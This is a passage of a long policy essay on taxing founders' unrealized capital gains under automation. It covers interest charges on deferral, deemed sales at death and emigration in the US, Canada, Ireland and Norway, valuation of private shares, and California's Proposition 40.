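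Leiserson would value every private asset once, when the tax begins, and from then on charge interest on the tax due on existing gains. This would largely solve the problem for people who are already rich, but not for people who found companies later. He would also collect advance payments of 2% of basis a year, which is $20 for a founder with a basis of $1,000.

Owners could also exploit the assumption of a constant return by adding money shortly before a sale. Suppose a $1 million stake has grown to $5 million after nine years. The owner puts in another $10 million and sells for $15 million a year later. Assuming a constant return, about 19% of the $4 million gain would be assigned to the last year without the extra money. With it, the share would rise to 45%. Leiserson would let the Treasury write rules against such late investments.

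A company could also pay out its value as dividends, leaving little gain to tax at sale. Wyden's bill therefore applies the charge to dividends above 125% of their average over the previous three years. Leiserson would add past dividends, with interest, to the sale price and give credit for the tax already paid on them.

### Owners who never sell, and owners who wait for repeal

A charge at sale collects nothing from a founder who keeps her shares unless some later event counts as a sale. Wyden's bill treats death and most gifts as sales. A trust has no death to trigger the tax, so it needs a separate deadline. The 2021 version of the bill would have required trusts that pass wealth down through generations to pay at least every 90 years, according to Roll Call's *Wyden details proposed tax on billionaires' unrealized gains* (2021). Leiserson would make trusts pay at least once a decade.

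Wyden also caps the charge, at 29% of the gain under present rates. At 5% interest, an owner covered throughout would reach the cap after about thirty years and could then delay selling without any further charge.

Owners may also delay selling in the hope that Congress will abolish the charge. Suppose the interest exactly cancels the benefit of delay, so that an owner otherwise doesn't care when she sells. If she sees a one in ten chance that Congress will soon abolish a $256 million charge, waiting is worth about $26 million to her. Owners have less to gain from the repeal of an annual tax, because repeal doesn't normally return tax already paid.

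Leiserson would apply each year's tax rate to that year's gain, so a later rate cut would not lower the tax on earlier gains. He concedes that a future Congress could change this rule too. Wyden's bill is more exposed to rate cuts because it applies the rate in force in the year of sale to the whole gain. If Congress cut the rate from 20% to 15% just before the founder sold, she would save about $200 million in ordinary tax and owe less interest.

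### The records

A seller using Auerbach's original formula needs only the sale price, the date she acquired the asset and the interest rates since then. To spread an actual gain, she also needs the purchase price and the date and amount of every later investment. Under Wyden's bill, someone with a large stake in a partnership has to notify the partnership, which then reports her share of each gain and how long it held the asset. If the partnership owns part of another partnership, it may have to notify that one in turn. These requirements are a burden, but Leiserson estimates that eliminating yearly valuations could cut compliance costs by more than half, provided the rules against tax avoidance don't add back much of the savings.

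Italy was the first country to try retrospective taxation, but repealed it after administrative and political difficulties, according to Alworth, Arachi and Hamaui's *What's Come to Perfection Perishes* (2003). They find that banks and other intermediaries can greatly reduce the work for taxpayers when everyone pays the same rate. A bank can do this for a portfolio of listed shares, but the founder of a private company would have to rely on her company's own books.

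## Treating death, gifts and emigration as sales

Congress could tax a founder who never sells her shares by treating another event, such as her death, a gift of the shares or a move abroad, as a sale at that day's market price. Tax lawyers call this deemed realization, or a deemed sale.

### Three rules for inherited shares

Suppose the founder dies with shares worth $1 billion that cost her almost nothing. Her heirs' income tax depends on which rule Congress applies.

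| Rule | Heirs' basis | Income tax at her death | Income tax if the heirs sell for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up (present law) | $1 billion | None | None |
| Carryover | Almost zero | None | $238 million |
| Deemed sale | $1 billion | $238 million | None |

Under carryover, the heirs take over her old basis, as people who receive gifts already do. This only postpones the tax, but the heirs also inherit her lock-in, because they would lose 23.8% of the shares' value to tax if they sold. They also need to know what she paid for each asset, perhaps decades earlier. Congress enacted a carryover rule in 1976, faced strong complaints about record-keeping, and repealed it in 1980 before it came into general use.

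A deemed sale also requires knowing the original purchase price, but only once. It weakens lock-in while the founder is alive. If she expects to die in ten years, the annual return she needs from another investment to justify selling an asset that returns 5% falls from about 7.9% to 6.2%. Borrowing until death would no longer help her avoid the tax.

The rule has to cover gifts too. If death triggered the tax but gifts did not, the founder could give her shares to her children and postpone the tax until they sold the shares or died.

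A deemed sale at death is also less likely to be struck down in court than a yearly tax on gains. Courts have long let Congress tax the transfer of property at death without dividing the tax among the states by population.

### Adding the estate tax

The 40% estate tax applies to the same shares. Without any exemptions, the founder's estate would owe $400 million under the step-up. With a deemed sale, the estate would first owe $238 million in income tax. That is a debt of the estate, so the estate tax would apply to the remaining $762 million and come to about $305 million, for a total of about $543 million. Her heirs would lose about $143 million more than they do now, which is less than the $238 million income tax because that tax reduces the estate tax.

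A deemed sale at death means two taxes fall on the same shares, which opponents call double taxation. But if the founder had sold everything the day before she died, her estate would have paid the same $543 million, so the deemed sale only removes the tax advantage of holding shares until death.

Carryover can cost the heirs even more. The estate would owe $400 million and the heirs another $238 million when they sold, for a total of $638 million, because the estate tax is calculated without subtracting the income tax the heirs will owe later. Congress could correct this by letting heirs deduct the estate tax from the gain, as they already can with inherited retirement accounts. They would then owe 23.8% of $600 million, and the total would again be $543 million.

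Replacing the estate tax with a deemed sale would cut the tax on the founder's shares from $400 million to $238 million, and an equally large estate built from taxed salaries would owe nothing.

### How Canada taxes gains at death

At the start of 1972, Canada replaced its federal estate tax with a tax on gains at death. As TaxPage's *Electing Out of Spousal Rollover on Death* (2021) explains, the law treats a Canadian resident as having sold all capital property at market value immediately before death, and the heirs take that value as their cost basis. If property has lost value, the loss first offsets the dead person's other capital gains for that year, according to the insurer Manulife. The American rule works against heirs in this case because it lowers their basis to market value, and no one can deduct the loss.

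Canada taxes only half of a gain, at the dead person's marginal rate, according to Barrett Tax Law. In Ontario, the top combined federal and provincial rate is about 53.5%, so the founder's estate would owe about $268 million. In 2024 the government proposed taxing two thirds of large gains, but dropped the plan the following year.

The main relief is for property left to a spouse, which passes at its original cost and is not taxed until the spouse sells it or dies. According to Manulife, a trust can also qualify if only the spouse is entitled to the income and nobody else can use the capital while the spouse is alive. The tax authorities read this condition strictly. CLEBC's *BC Estate Planning and Wealth Preservation* (2026), a handbook for lawyers, says they have argued that a trust fails the test if powers commonly found in wills would let other people use its capital. An executor can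 also decline the relief, which makes sense if the dead person had unused losses, because the losses can cancel the taxable gain and the spouse still gets the higher cost for tax purposes.

Gains on a family's main home are normally exempt. Parents can leave a working farm to a child at its original cost, and a lifetime exemption of C$1.25 million covers gains on farms and qualifying small-business shares.

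Canada Revenue Agency's *Election To Defer Payment Of Income Tax* lets estates that are short of cash pay in up to ten equal yearly installments. The estate must provide security that the government accepts, as Canada Revenue Agency's *Death and Tax Payment over 10 Years* (2022) explains. An executor who had to pay at once might have to sell assets at fire-sale prices (Knowledge Bureau, 2015). Quebec gives the estates of some large shareholders more time. Revenu Québec's *Election to Defer the Payment of Income Tax* (2025) lets them defer the provincial tax on shares in certain public companies for up to twenty years.

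In Canada, the gain from the deemed sale at death goes on the dead person's last tax return with gains from real sales, so income tax totals do not show how much tax the deemed sale raises. Compliance depends heavily on executors, who become personally liable for unpaid tax if they distribute the property before the tax agency issues a clearance certificate. The rule has lasted more than fifty years, which is good evidence that a rich country can run such a tax.

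It is weaker evidence that the tax would catch a fortune like the founder's, because Canadian owners can limit what they owe through an "estate freeze". The owner of a private company exchanges her ordinary shares for preferred shares with a value fixed at today's level, and her children buy new ordinary shares for almost nothing. An early freeze saves more tax when the company grows quickly. Suppose the founder did this when her company stake was worth $1 billion, and it was worth $10 billion when she died. Her estate would owe tax on $1 billion. The other $9 billion of gain would belong to her children, who would owe nothing until they sold or died.

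### American proposals and the family farm

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in December 2024 that taxing gains at death would raise between $197 billion and $536 billion from 2025 to 2034, according to Bloomberg Government's *Increasingly Automated World Demands Modern, Fairer Tax Code* (2025). Peter Gariepy, the accountant who wrote the article, would use the money to lower the top tax rates on wages to the rate on capital gains. He argues that the government should not tax a person's paycheck more heavily than an algorithm's investment returns. But even the higher estimate averages about $54 billion a year, or 2% of what the individual income tax now collects, which would probably pay for only a small part of his tax cut.

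Dynan and colleagues report that the law professor Zachary Liscow includes ending the step-up among reforms that need neither untested constitutional theories nor complex valuations. He is right about valuation if Congress chooses carryover, but a deemed sale requires an appraisal of private shares. The estate tax already requires one for very large estates.

The most common objection to taxing gains at death concerns farms and family businesses. A family may own land worth millions but have little cash, so a tax at death could force the heirs to sell the farm that supports them. Gariepy notes that President Biden's proposal for 2022 included an exemption of $2.5 million per couple and protections for family farms and small businesses. By 2024 the administration had raised the exemption to $5 million per person. It would also have let heirs postpone the tax for as long as the family owned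 and ran the business, or spread the tax on hard-to-sell assets over fifteen years.

Suppose a couple leave a farm with a gain of $15 million. With a $10 million exemption, the heirs would owe 23.8% of $5 million, or $1.19 million. Spread over fifteen years, that is about $79,000 a year before interest, and they would pay nothing while they kept farming. The same exemption would save the founder's family only $2.4 million, so Congress can protect nearly all farms without giving up much of the tax on her shares.

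The open-ended postponement is riskier. If the founder's children joined the management of her private company, they might claim to be running a family business and put off paying the $238 million indefinitely. Congress could prevent this by limiting the size of the businesses that qualify. Heirs with listed shares hardly need the relief, since they can sell some to pay.

### The case for taxing inheritances

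Trammell and Patel favor heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn child. They argue that people usually care less about what their heirs will receive than about what they can spend themselves. They also cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer. A tax on heirs gives people little reason to save less for their own old age.

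This advantage would matter more in a fully automated economy, where a fall in saving would permanently slow growth. The argument does not depend on whether heirs deserve their money, and in the economy Trammell and Patel describe, almost nobody's income would have much to do with merit.

Their evidence is less convincing for the founder than for an ordinary retiree. She spends $1 million a year and could not use up $1 billion even in a very long old age, so she isn't keeping most of her fortune in case she lives longer than expected. She may want to keep control of her company or make her children rich. If she is saving for her children, a tax at death could lead her to spend more or give more to charity.

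An inheritance tax applies to everything the heirs receive, including savings from taxed wages, while a deemed sale applies only to gains that the income tax has not taxed. An inheritance tax is therefore better suited to limiting inherited wealth.

### Owners who live longer or never die

Longer lives would weaken both taxes by postponing them. If medical progress allowed the founder to live to 120, she could defer tax on her gains for several more decades. Trammell and Patel note that if life spans grew faster than the age at which people have children, wealth could pile up among the very old. Parents might respond by giving more away earlier. If the law treated gifts as sales, the tax would then come due sooner.

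Because trusts don't die, most Canadian trusts face a deemed sale every 21 years. The Canada Revenue Agency lets a trust pay the tax in ten yearly installments if it provides security. But trustees can usually avoid the 21-year tax by transferring the shares to beneficiaries in Canada at their original cost before the deadline. The gain is then taxed when the beneficiaries sell or die.

The Biden administration proposed limiting deferral in trusts to 90 years, as Wyden had in 2021. A family that never sold would eventually owe some tax, but four generations might benefit from deferral first.

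Foundations can last forever too. The founder could leave her shares to a foundation, which would normally avoid both the estate tax and any income tax on her gain. Her family could run it, though they couldn't legally spend its money on themselves. American foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that starts with $1 billion and spends only the minimum stays the same size if it earns 5% a year, but grows to about $17 billion in thirty years if it earns 15%.

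Trammell and Patel therefore expect the 5% minimum to become almost meaningless under full automation unless Congress raises it. They also suggest a minimum spending rate for rich individuals, with the government taking any shortfall. This would in effect be a 100% tax on saving above some level, which they admit is ham-fisted. It would do far more than recover the benefit of deferral, and it would encourage waste.

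### Deemed sales on a fixed date

Instead of waiting for the owner to die, a government can treat assets as sold after a set number of years. The owner pays tax on the gain, the basis rises to the current value, and the period starts again. The table gives the effective annual rate on an asset bought at market price, assuming a 23.8% tax on the gain at the end of each period.

| Years between deemed sales | 5% growth | 15% growth |
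|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 21% | 17% |
| 21 | 16% | 9% |
| 30 | 14% | 7% |
| 90 | 6% | 2% |

An eight-year cycle removes most of the benefit of deferral when shares grow by 5% a year. At 15% growth it removes less, but the effective rate is still more than twice the 7% for a single sale after thirty years.

The tax comes due in large amounts, though. Suppose the founder had just used other money to pay the tax on her first $1 billion and kept all her shares. After eight years of 15% annual growth, they would be worth $3.06 billion, and she would owe $490 million all at once. A crash soon afterward would create the same need for refunds as a yearly tax would.

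Ireland has taxed gains on investment funds and life insurance policies on an eight-year cycle since 2006. According to a written answer from the Oireachtas (2018), the Irish parliament, investors owe no yearly tax on income or gains that build up inside these investments. Every eight years after buying, they pay tax on the gain as if they had sold. When they do sell, they subtract the tax already paid from the bill. In the Oireachtas' *Tax Code* (2024), the finance minister said the government had designed the rule to stop people from deferring tax indefinitely.

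Suppose an Irish saver puts €10,000 into a fund that grows by 5% a year. After eight years she has a gain of €4,775 and owes about €1,814 at the current 38% rate. The eight-year rule gives her an effective annual rate of 34%. If she could wait thirty years and pay only at sale, her effective rate would be 24%.

Irish savers and fund managers dislike the rule. Irish Funds, the industry's association, objects that the rule tightly limits relief for losses, lacks a clear policy rationale and has no equivalent abroad. The complaint about losses is serious, as it is for any tax on unsold gains. The other two are overstated, because the minister has given a clear rationale and Canada's 21-year rule for trusts works in a similar way.

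A better objection is that Ireland's eight-year tax falls on the wrong people. It applies to a saver with a few thousand euros in an index fund but not to an Irish founder who owns shares directly in her own company.

In October 2024, an official review recommended abolishing the rule that treats holdings in Irish funds and life policies as sold every eight years, and cutting the tax rate on them to 33%, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Review backs 33% tax rate on funds* (2024). A year later, the government cut the rate from 41% to 38% but kept the rule, even though a junior finance minister called it an "anomaly", according to The Irish Times' *ETF investing anomaly endures as deemed disposal left untouched in budget* (2025).

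The rule also survived the October 2026 budget, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland goes Swedish on investment, but deemed disposal remains a problem* (2026). But from July 2027, small savers can put €12,000 a year into a new kind of investment account, according to The Irish Times' *Firms offering new personal investment accounts must register with Revenue* (2026). Law Society of Ireland's *Finance Bill to set out investment-account details* (2026) reports that the eight-year rule will not apply inside these accounts and that the government will review it for other investments from the 2028 budget onward. Arthur Cox's *Roadmap for the Taxation of Retail Investment Published* (2026) notes that the government has not promised to abolish the rule.

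Savers with the new accounts will pay a low flat tax every year on the account's value above a threshold, which the provider will calculate and pay for them. At least for these accounts, Ireland is replacing an occasional tax on unsold gains with a yearly tax on wealth, rather than returning to taxing gains only at sale.

### Leaving the country

If a country taxes gains only when its residents sell, the founder could move to a country with no capital gains tax and sell there. Many governments therefore treat emigration as a sale. Canada does, but people who leave can postpone paying the tax by using the Canada Revenue Agency's *T1244 Election, under Subsection 220(4.5) of the Income Tax Act*. They have to provide security for large amounts.

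The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American founder who moved to Singapore would still be taxed unless she gave up her citizenship. Under section 877A of the tax code, people who give up citizenship and are worth at least $2 million generally pay tax as if they had sold everything the day before. The law exempts roughly the first $900,000 of gain, so the founder would owe close to $238 million. She could postpone the tax until she sold or died, but only if she provided security, paid interest and waived any treaty right that would stop the IRS from collecting. If she later gave money to children who had stayed in the United States, they could owe a separate 40% tax on it.

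The same exit tax applies to people who give up a green card after holding it in at least eight of the past fifteen years. An immigrant founder who has worked on a visa, or has had a green card for only five years, can leave without owing it. The United States generally doesn't tax foreigners living abroad when they sell shares, so her whole gain could escape US tax.

Norway has a stricter rule for residents, whatever their citizenship. It taxes gains on shares at 37.84%, which would be about $378 million for the founder. Until late 2022, people who left owed no exit tax if they kept their shares for five years. People who have left since March 2024 generally have to pay within twelve years, and they can do so in equal installments without interest. The founder would pay $31.5 million a year. If she could earn 5% on the money she had not yet paid, spreading out the payments would reduce the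 cost to about $280 million in today's money.

A number of rich Norwegians moved to Switzerland around 2022, after their government raised taxes on wealth and dividends. Switzerland generally doesn't tax private investors' gains on shares, and the five-year rule let people who left in time avoid Norwegian tax on gains from before they moved. Their departures show that some owners will move when leaving can cancel a large tax bill, but are much weaker evidence of how many would leave if departure itself triggered the tax.

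American evidence is also limited. Only a few thousand people give up US citizenship in a typical year, and many of them already live abroad. Eduardo Saverin, a co-founder of Facebook, gave up his in 2011, months before the company listed on the stock market. He was living in Singapore and denied that tax was the reason. But the timing illustrates a weakness of exit taxes, which apply to the value of assets on the day of departure and not to any growth after that.

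If the founder left when her shares were worth $50 million, she would owe about $12 million, and the United States would never tax the next $950 million of gains. If she waited until her shares reached $1 billion, leaving would still avoid the tax on later growth. Over ten years, that tax would be $150 million if the shares grew 5% a year and $725 million if they grew 15%. If AI raises returns, owners who expect fast growth will have more to gain by leaving early.

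Moving between states is much easier, because nobody has to give up citizenship and no state charges an exit tax on shares. A founder who moved from California to Texas before selling could save up to $133 million in state tax on her $1 billion. Dynan and colleagues cite estimates by Boll, Saez and Zucman that California's billionaires paid individual income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth each year from 2023 to 2025. The same economists expect that a permanent state wealth tax would raise substantial revenue even after some billionaires left. Saez and Zucman supported the wealth tax that California voters rejected, so their estimates are unlikely to persuade opponents. But a federal tax would be harder to escape than the state tax they studied.

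### Moving capital and moving owners

Trammell and Patel worry more about capital leaving than about people leaving, because they argue that people care far more about where they live than about where their investments are. They expect competition for investment to push down taxes on capital unless governments coordinate, and they think full automation would make that competition fiercer.

One reason is that equipment would wear out or become obsolete faster. A company rarely ships an old factory abroad, but it can build the replacement there. Investors can also choose from more locations once machines no longer need skilled workers nearby. A data center or robot factory could operate in an almost empty country, and perhaps eventually in international waters or in space.

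These arguments are strongest against taxes that depend on where capital is, such as a property tax on data centers or a corporate tax on profits earned in the United States. The founder owes tax on her gains wherever her company builds, so she can avoid it only by emigrating, hiding the shares or finding a gap in the law. Dynan and colleagues warn that capital mobility would reduce the revenue from higher capital taxes and increase their harm to growth, but the size of both effects depends on which tax Congress raises.

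A tax on residents can still affect investment in the country. If American owners save less, companies may have to pay more to raise money. But much of that money comes from investors the tax would not reach. Gariepy reports that taxable accounts held only 28% of US stock in 2022, down from 81% in 1965.

Capital mobility also weakens the corporate tax as a backstop. If AI companies can move their profits and machines abroad, the United States will depend more on taxing the people who own them, including when they die or emigrate. That requires knowing what they own in other countries. A 2010 law imposed a 30% tax on payments from the United States to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers' accounts, and Trammell and Patel credit the law with ending Switzerland's banking secrecy for Americans.

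That threat works because foreign banks need access to the American economy. Trammell and Patel fear that under full automation, a country that attracted enough capital could outgrow the rest of the world and ignore such sanctions. They hope that AI will make it easier for governments to monitor one another and keep their agreements, but they call this hope tenuous.

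## Valuing private shares and finding the cash to pay

While the founder's company is unlisted, her shares have no market price. A tax on her gain each year, at her death or when she emigrates therefore requires another way to value the shares, and she needs a way to raise the cash. In November 2026 Californians rejected a ballot measure that included detailed rules for both.

### Why one company has several prices

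The founder's 20% stake counts as $1 billion because investors last valued the company at $5 billion, when they paid $500 million in a funding round for new shares that made up 10% of it. But they bought preferred shares, which usually entitle them to get their money back before owners of common shares, like the founder, receive anything.

Suppose the company will soon be sold for either $6 billion or $400 million, with equal odds. At $6 billion, the investors take their 10%, or $600 million. At $400 million, they take everything, because the first $500 million belongs to them. On average they get the $500 million they paid, so their price was fair. The founder gets either $1.2 billion or nothing, so her shares are worth $600 million on average. A 23.8% tax based on the funding round's valuation would cost her $238 million, when the right amount is about $143 million.

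The gap shrinks as failure becomes less likely. If the bad outcome had only a one-in-ten chance and $500 million was still a fair price for the preferred shares, hers would be worth about $920 million. When a company lists, preferred shares normally convert into common shares, which closes the gap.

The finance economists Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev estimated in 2020 that funding rounds overstated the value of 135 large American start-ups by an average of 48%, and the value of their common shares by 56%. Their sample predates the AI boom, and the overstatement is probably smaller for AI developers that are very unlikely to fail.

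Valuations from funding rounds also go out of date quickly. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion on February 12, 2026. On May 28 it sold 3% of its shares for $29 billion, which implied a valuation of about $965 billion. At these prices, the value of a 1% stake rose from $3.8 billion to about $9.65 billion in fifteen weeks.

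Some private companies occasionally let employees sell common shares to outside investors. The prices in these sales are a better guide to the value of the founder's shares, but the company decides who may sell and how much, so the sales aren't an open market.

Companies that grant stock options also pay for appraisals of their common shares, usually once a year. Employees can owe extra tax if their options let them buy shares below market value, so a low appraisal suits both them and the company. The IRS can generally reject an independent appraisal of this kind only if it is grossly unreasonable.

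Estate tax valuations tend to be low too. They use the price a willing buyer would pay for the particular stake, and buyers pay less for shares that don't bring control or are hard to resell. If an appraiser takes 30% off for both reasons, a $1 billion stake becomes $700 million, and the estate saves $120 million in tax.

### Disputes and later corrections

Owners and tax authorities can disagree widely about what private shares are worth. After the newspaper owner Samuel Newhouse died in 1979, the IRS claimed more than $600 million in estate tax, mostly because it valued his shares in the family company far above the family's figure. In 1990 the Tax Court sided with the family. The company had several classes of shares, and a buyer would have paid less because the rights attached to them were unclear.

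IRS statisticians have also compared estate tax returns with Forbes magazine's estimates of the same people's wealth, and found that the returns reported only about half as much. Low appraisals explain part of the difference. But Forbes also misses some debts and counts some wealth that belongs to a spouse or a trust, so the gap overstates how much estates undervalue their assets.

Under a tax on gains, a later sale can correct a wrong valuation, because the value used for the tax becomes the owner's new basis. Suppose the founder's shares are worth $1 billion, but an appraiser values them at $600 million and she pays $142.8 million. Three years later she sells them for $1 billion. She has a further gain of $400 million and pays the missing $95.2 million. The low appraisal has only given her three years' use of that money, worth about $15 million at 5% interest, and a charge for the delay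 could recover that too. A sale also corrects a valuation that was too high if the government refunds tax on the resulting loss.

This works only if the later gain is taxable. If she dies before selling, the step-up makes the undervaluation permanent. With the estate tax, later capital gains tax makes up for only part of an undervaluation. Heirs who inherit a $1 billion stake appraised at $700 million have a basis of $700 million, so they owe $71.4 million if they sell for $1 billion, about 60% of what the low appraisal saved the estate.

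### Ways to pay

Suppose the founder owes $238 million on her unlisted shares and has no other large assets. The table shows what happens if the company loses 75% of its value soon afterward. It leaves out interest and any refund for the loss.

| How she pays | Her stake in the company | Her net wealth after the fall | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells shares at full value | 15.2% | $191 million | $238 million |
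| Sells shares at a 20% discount | 14% | $176 million | $238 million |
| Borrows from a bank | 20% | $12 million | $238 million |
| Pays the government later, with interest | 20% | $12 million | $238 million, if she can pay |
| Hands over 23.8% of her shares | 15.2% | $191 million | Shares worth $60 million |
| Owes 23.8% of what her shares eventually bring | 20% | $191 million | A claim worth $60 million |

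If buyers are scarce, she has to sell more of the company to raise the cash. Borrowing or paying in installments lets her keep her whole stake at first, but after the crash she would have to sell almost all of it to pay what she owes. The bank bears the risk that she can't repay a loan, while the government bears the risk under installments or deferral, so the government may reasonably ask for security.

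In the last two cases the government shares the company's risk. It gets $60 million after the crash, but it would get $714 million if the company tripled in value. She keeps all her votes in the last case, and she could also keep them when handing over shares if the government accepted non-voting shares.

Paying in shares also avoids most of the valuation problem for her. Her basis is almost zero, so she owes 23.8% of her shares whatever they are worth. An investor who paid $500 million for an equal stake still needs a valuation, because he owes 11.9% of his shares if they are worth $1 billion but only 4% if they are worth $600 million.

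### How Proposition 40 would have valued private companies

California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of billionaires who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. It would have applied to their wealth at the end of that year, excluding real estate they owned directly. Boll and colleagues put unsold gains at 80% or more of that wealth, which makes the measure roughly equivalent to a one-time 6.25% tax on those gains.

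The rate rose from zero at $1 billion of net worth to the full 5% at $1.1 billion, so the founder would have owed nothing on exactly $1 billion. Suppose instead that she lives in California and investors last valued her company at $10 billion. Her 20% stake is worth $2 billion, and she owes $100 million in tax.

For a private company, the measure's text, in GrowSF's *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act*, started from a formula:

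value of stake = share owned × (book value + 7.5 × average yearly profit)

Book value is the company's assets minus its debts in its accounts. The profit figure is an average over up to three years, or zero if that average is negative. If the founder's company has a book value of $3 billion and has always lost money, her stake comes to only $600 million, and she owes no tax.

The drafters expected this problem. *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax* (Galle, Gamage and colleagues) explains that they took the formula from Switzerland but added a minimum because the formula works badly for new technology companies without profits. The minimum would be the company's highest valuation in any funding round or other sale of its shares in the two years before the valuation date. It raises the value of the founder's stake from $600 million back to $2 billion.

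The minimum treats common shares as if they were preferred. If her shares were worth 60% of the headline figure, as in the earlier example, she would have $1.2 billion and should owe $60 million. To avoid the $100 million bill, she would need clear and convincing evidence that the round significantly overstated the company's value. The measure also banned discounts that would value part of a company below its proportional share of the whole. Stout, a valuation firm, noted that this ban might contradict another instruction telling appraisers to find the price a buyer would pay.

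A founder could also reduce her tax by postponing a funding round until 2027. Boll and colleagues accept that such delays could in theory have reduced investment in 2026. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, when the measure was already public, but one extremely successful company is weak evidence about other companies.

In *The Proposed California Billionaire Wealth Tax Produces Inequities and Adverse Incentives*, Ball and Sutherland make several objections to the formula. They cite a survey in which 68% of private American companies followed standard accounting rules and 60% of those had audited accounts, so about two fifths of all the companies met both conditions. The problem is probably smaller for companies that make someone a billionaire, since large investors usually insist on audits.

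Their point about research is more relevant to AI. If a company spends $1 billion on a data center, the building and equipment count toward its book value, but accounting rules generally treat $1 billion spent on research as an expense that adds nothing to book value. The formula would therefore give two such companies very different values even if their investments were equally successful. A recent funding round would correct much of this by setting a minimum valuation, but a company that had not raised money for two years would have no such minimum.

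Penalties discouraged low valuations. If the founder reported $60 million of tax and the state established that she owed $100 million, she could owe a penalty of $16 million, and her appraiser could owe up to $1.6 million. She could avoid her penalty by disclosing the relevant facts if she had a reasonable basis for her figure.

The state had ten years after she filed to bill her for underpaid tax, and Galle and colleagues say later sales at higher prices would have led to adjustments. Those adjustments would help when a company sold shares soon after the valuation date. But if the founder's company listed at $30 billion two years later, it would be much harder to tell an undervaluation from real growth. A tax on gains avoids this problem because it taxes the later growth anyway.

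### The dispute over voting shares

Proposition 40 presumed that an owner's percentage stake in a private company was at least as large as her percentage of the votes. This mattered to founders whose shares carry extra votes. If a founder held 20% of the shares but 60% of the votes in a $10 billion company, the presumption would value her $2 billion stake at $6 billion. She would owe $300 million, or 15% of the stake's real value.

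Critics said the same rule could apply to listed companies. Garry Tan, a technology founder, claimed that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, would face an effective tax of 50%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth around $4 trillion. Each founder owned about 3% of it and, by Tan's account, had about 30% of the votes. A 5% tax on 30% of the company would be $60 billion, half the value of each man's shares.

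The drafters called this a misreading in a January memo, summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Galle et al.: Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares* (2026). They said that the rule excluded shares in listed companies and that an owner could submit an appraisal in any case. But Walczak, in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, points out that shares with extra votes are usually not listed themselves and turn into ordinary shares when the owner sells them. They might therefore have counted as private under the measure's wording, although he accepts that the tax agency could have chosen the drafters' reading. The law firm Hanson Bridgett also found the wording unclear.

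Page and Brin were unlikely to face the 50% tax, because ordinary Alphabet shares trade every day and they could easily have shown that the presumption overstated their holdings many times over. The drafters were less convincing about private companies. They said an owner could choose an appraisal, but the text required clear and convincing evidence that the presumed value was substantially wrong. A founder whose company had no recent share sales might have found that hard to provide.

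### How Californian founders could have paid

Taxpayers could have paid in five equal yearly installments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. The founder would have paid $20 million a year for five years, plus about $15 million in charges in total. If her shares had crashed, she would still have owed the full amount.

Ball and Sutherland warn that founders might have to sell 5% of their shares and could lose control. Galle and colleagues reply that if Mark Zuckerberg sold 5% of his Meta shares, his stake in the company would fall only from 13.7% to 13%. Both underestimate how much someone would have to sell if her shares had almost no basis, because the sale itself is taxable. At a combined federal and California rate of 37.1%, the founder would have to sell $159 million of shares to keep $100 million. That is about 8% of her holding, and selling it would reduce her stake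 in the company from 20% to 18.4%. A sale of that size would rarely decide who controlled a company, but someone with 51% of the votes could lose her majority.

Owners with few listed shares could also choose an optional deferral account. A person qualified if her tax exceeded the value of her publicly traded assets. A founder with $2 billion of private shares and nothing else would qualify, but one who also had $150 million of listed shares would not.

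The founder could put her private shares in the account and pay nothing at first. She would owe 5% of whatever she took out, including dividends and the proceeds of sales. If she eventually sold the shares for $8 billion, she would pay $400 million, compared with $10 million if they sold for only $200 million. She would still owe the tax if she left California, and her estate would pay it when she died.

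This design largely solved the valuation problem, because the later price determined the tax. The Tax Foundation objected that deferral risked taxing wealth that no longer existed. That criticism applies more to the installments than to the account, where the tax would have fallen with the company's value. A stronger objection is that a one-time tax on wealth in 2026 would have become a claim on growth for decades afterward.

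### Estimates of revenue and departures

Galle and colleagues estimated that the measure would raise about $100 billion, which is 5% of the $2.18 trillion owned by California's 213 billionaires, less 10% for avoidance. Opponents objected that the estimate included people who had already left. Boll and colleagues later removed Larry Ellison, who had declared himself a Florida resident in 2023, and added billionaires who were not US citizens. The remaining fortunes had grown by then, and the new estimate was still about $100 billion. Emmanuel Saez helped write both estimates and the measure.

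The official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, gave a more cautious estimate. The state's Legislative Analyst expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars over several years, with administrative costs that could reach tens of millions a year. The state would therefore have spent little on valuing a few hundred fortunes compared with the revenue, though the taxpayers would also have had to pay their own appraisers.

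There was more disagreement about people leaving. Boll and colleagues start from evidence that state estate taxes, at an average rate of 8.25%, reduce the number of very rich people who die in a state by 35%. Scaling that effect proportionally, a 5% tax that people expected would shrink the tax base by about 21%. Proposition 40 left little time to avoid the tax by moving, because the date for determining residence came about five weeks after the final text appeared. But people could still leave to avoid future wealth taxes, and the state would then lose their income tax payments.

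Boll and colleagues estimate that billionaires pay California about $3.2 billion a year in income tax. If the state permanently lost a quarter of that, or $800 million a year, the loss would be worth about $27 billion today at 3% interest. Losing all of it would amount to about $107 billion, slightly more than the tax was supposed to raise. The losses would be larger if the payments would otherwise have grown. The Legislative Analyst at first described a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars or more a year as "likely", while the voter guide described a loss of under $1 billion as "possible".

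Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* reached the opposite conclusion. Its starting estimate of $94.2 billion was close to the drafters' figure, but it projected a net loss of $24.7 billion after allowing for departures and lost income tax. A loss that large would require many billionaires to escape the tax and stay away from California. The California Tax Foundation was more pessimistic still, estimating that departures and their wider effects would cost the state $3.53 billion to $4.49 billion a year. Boll and colleagues estimate that all the state's billionaires together pay less than that in income tax, so the foundation's figure depends heavily on the wider effects.

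### The vote, and what Proposition 42 changed

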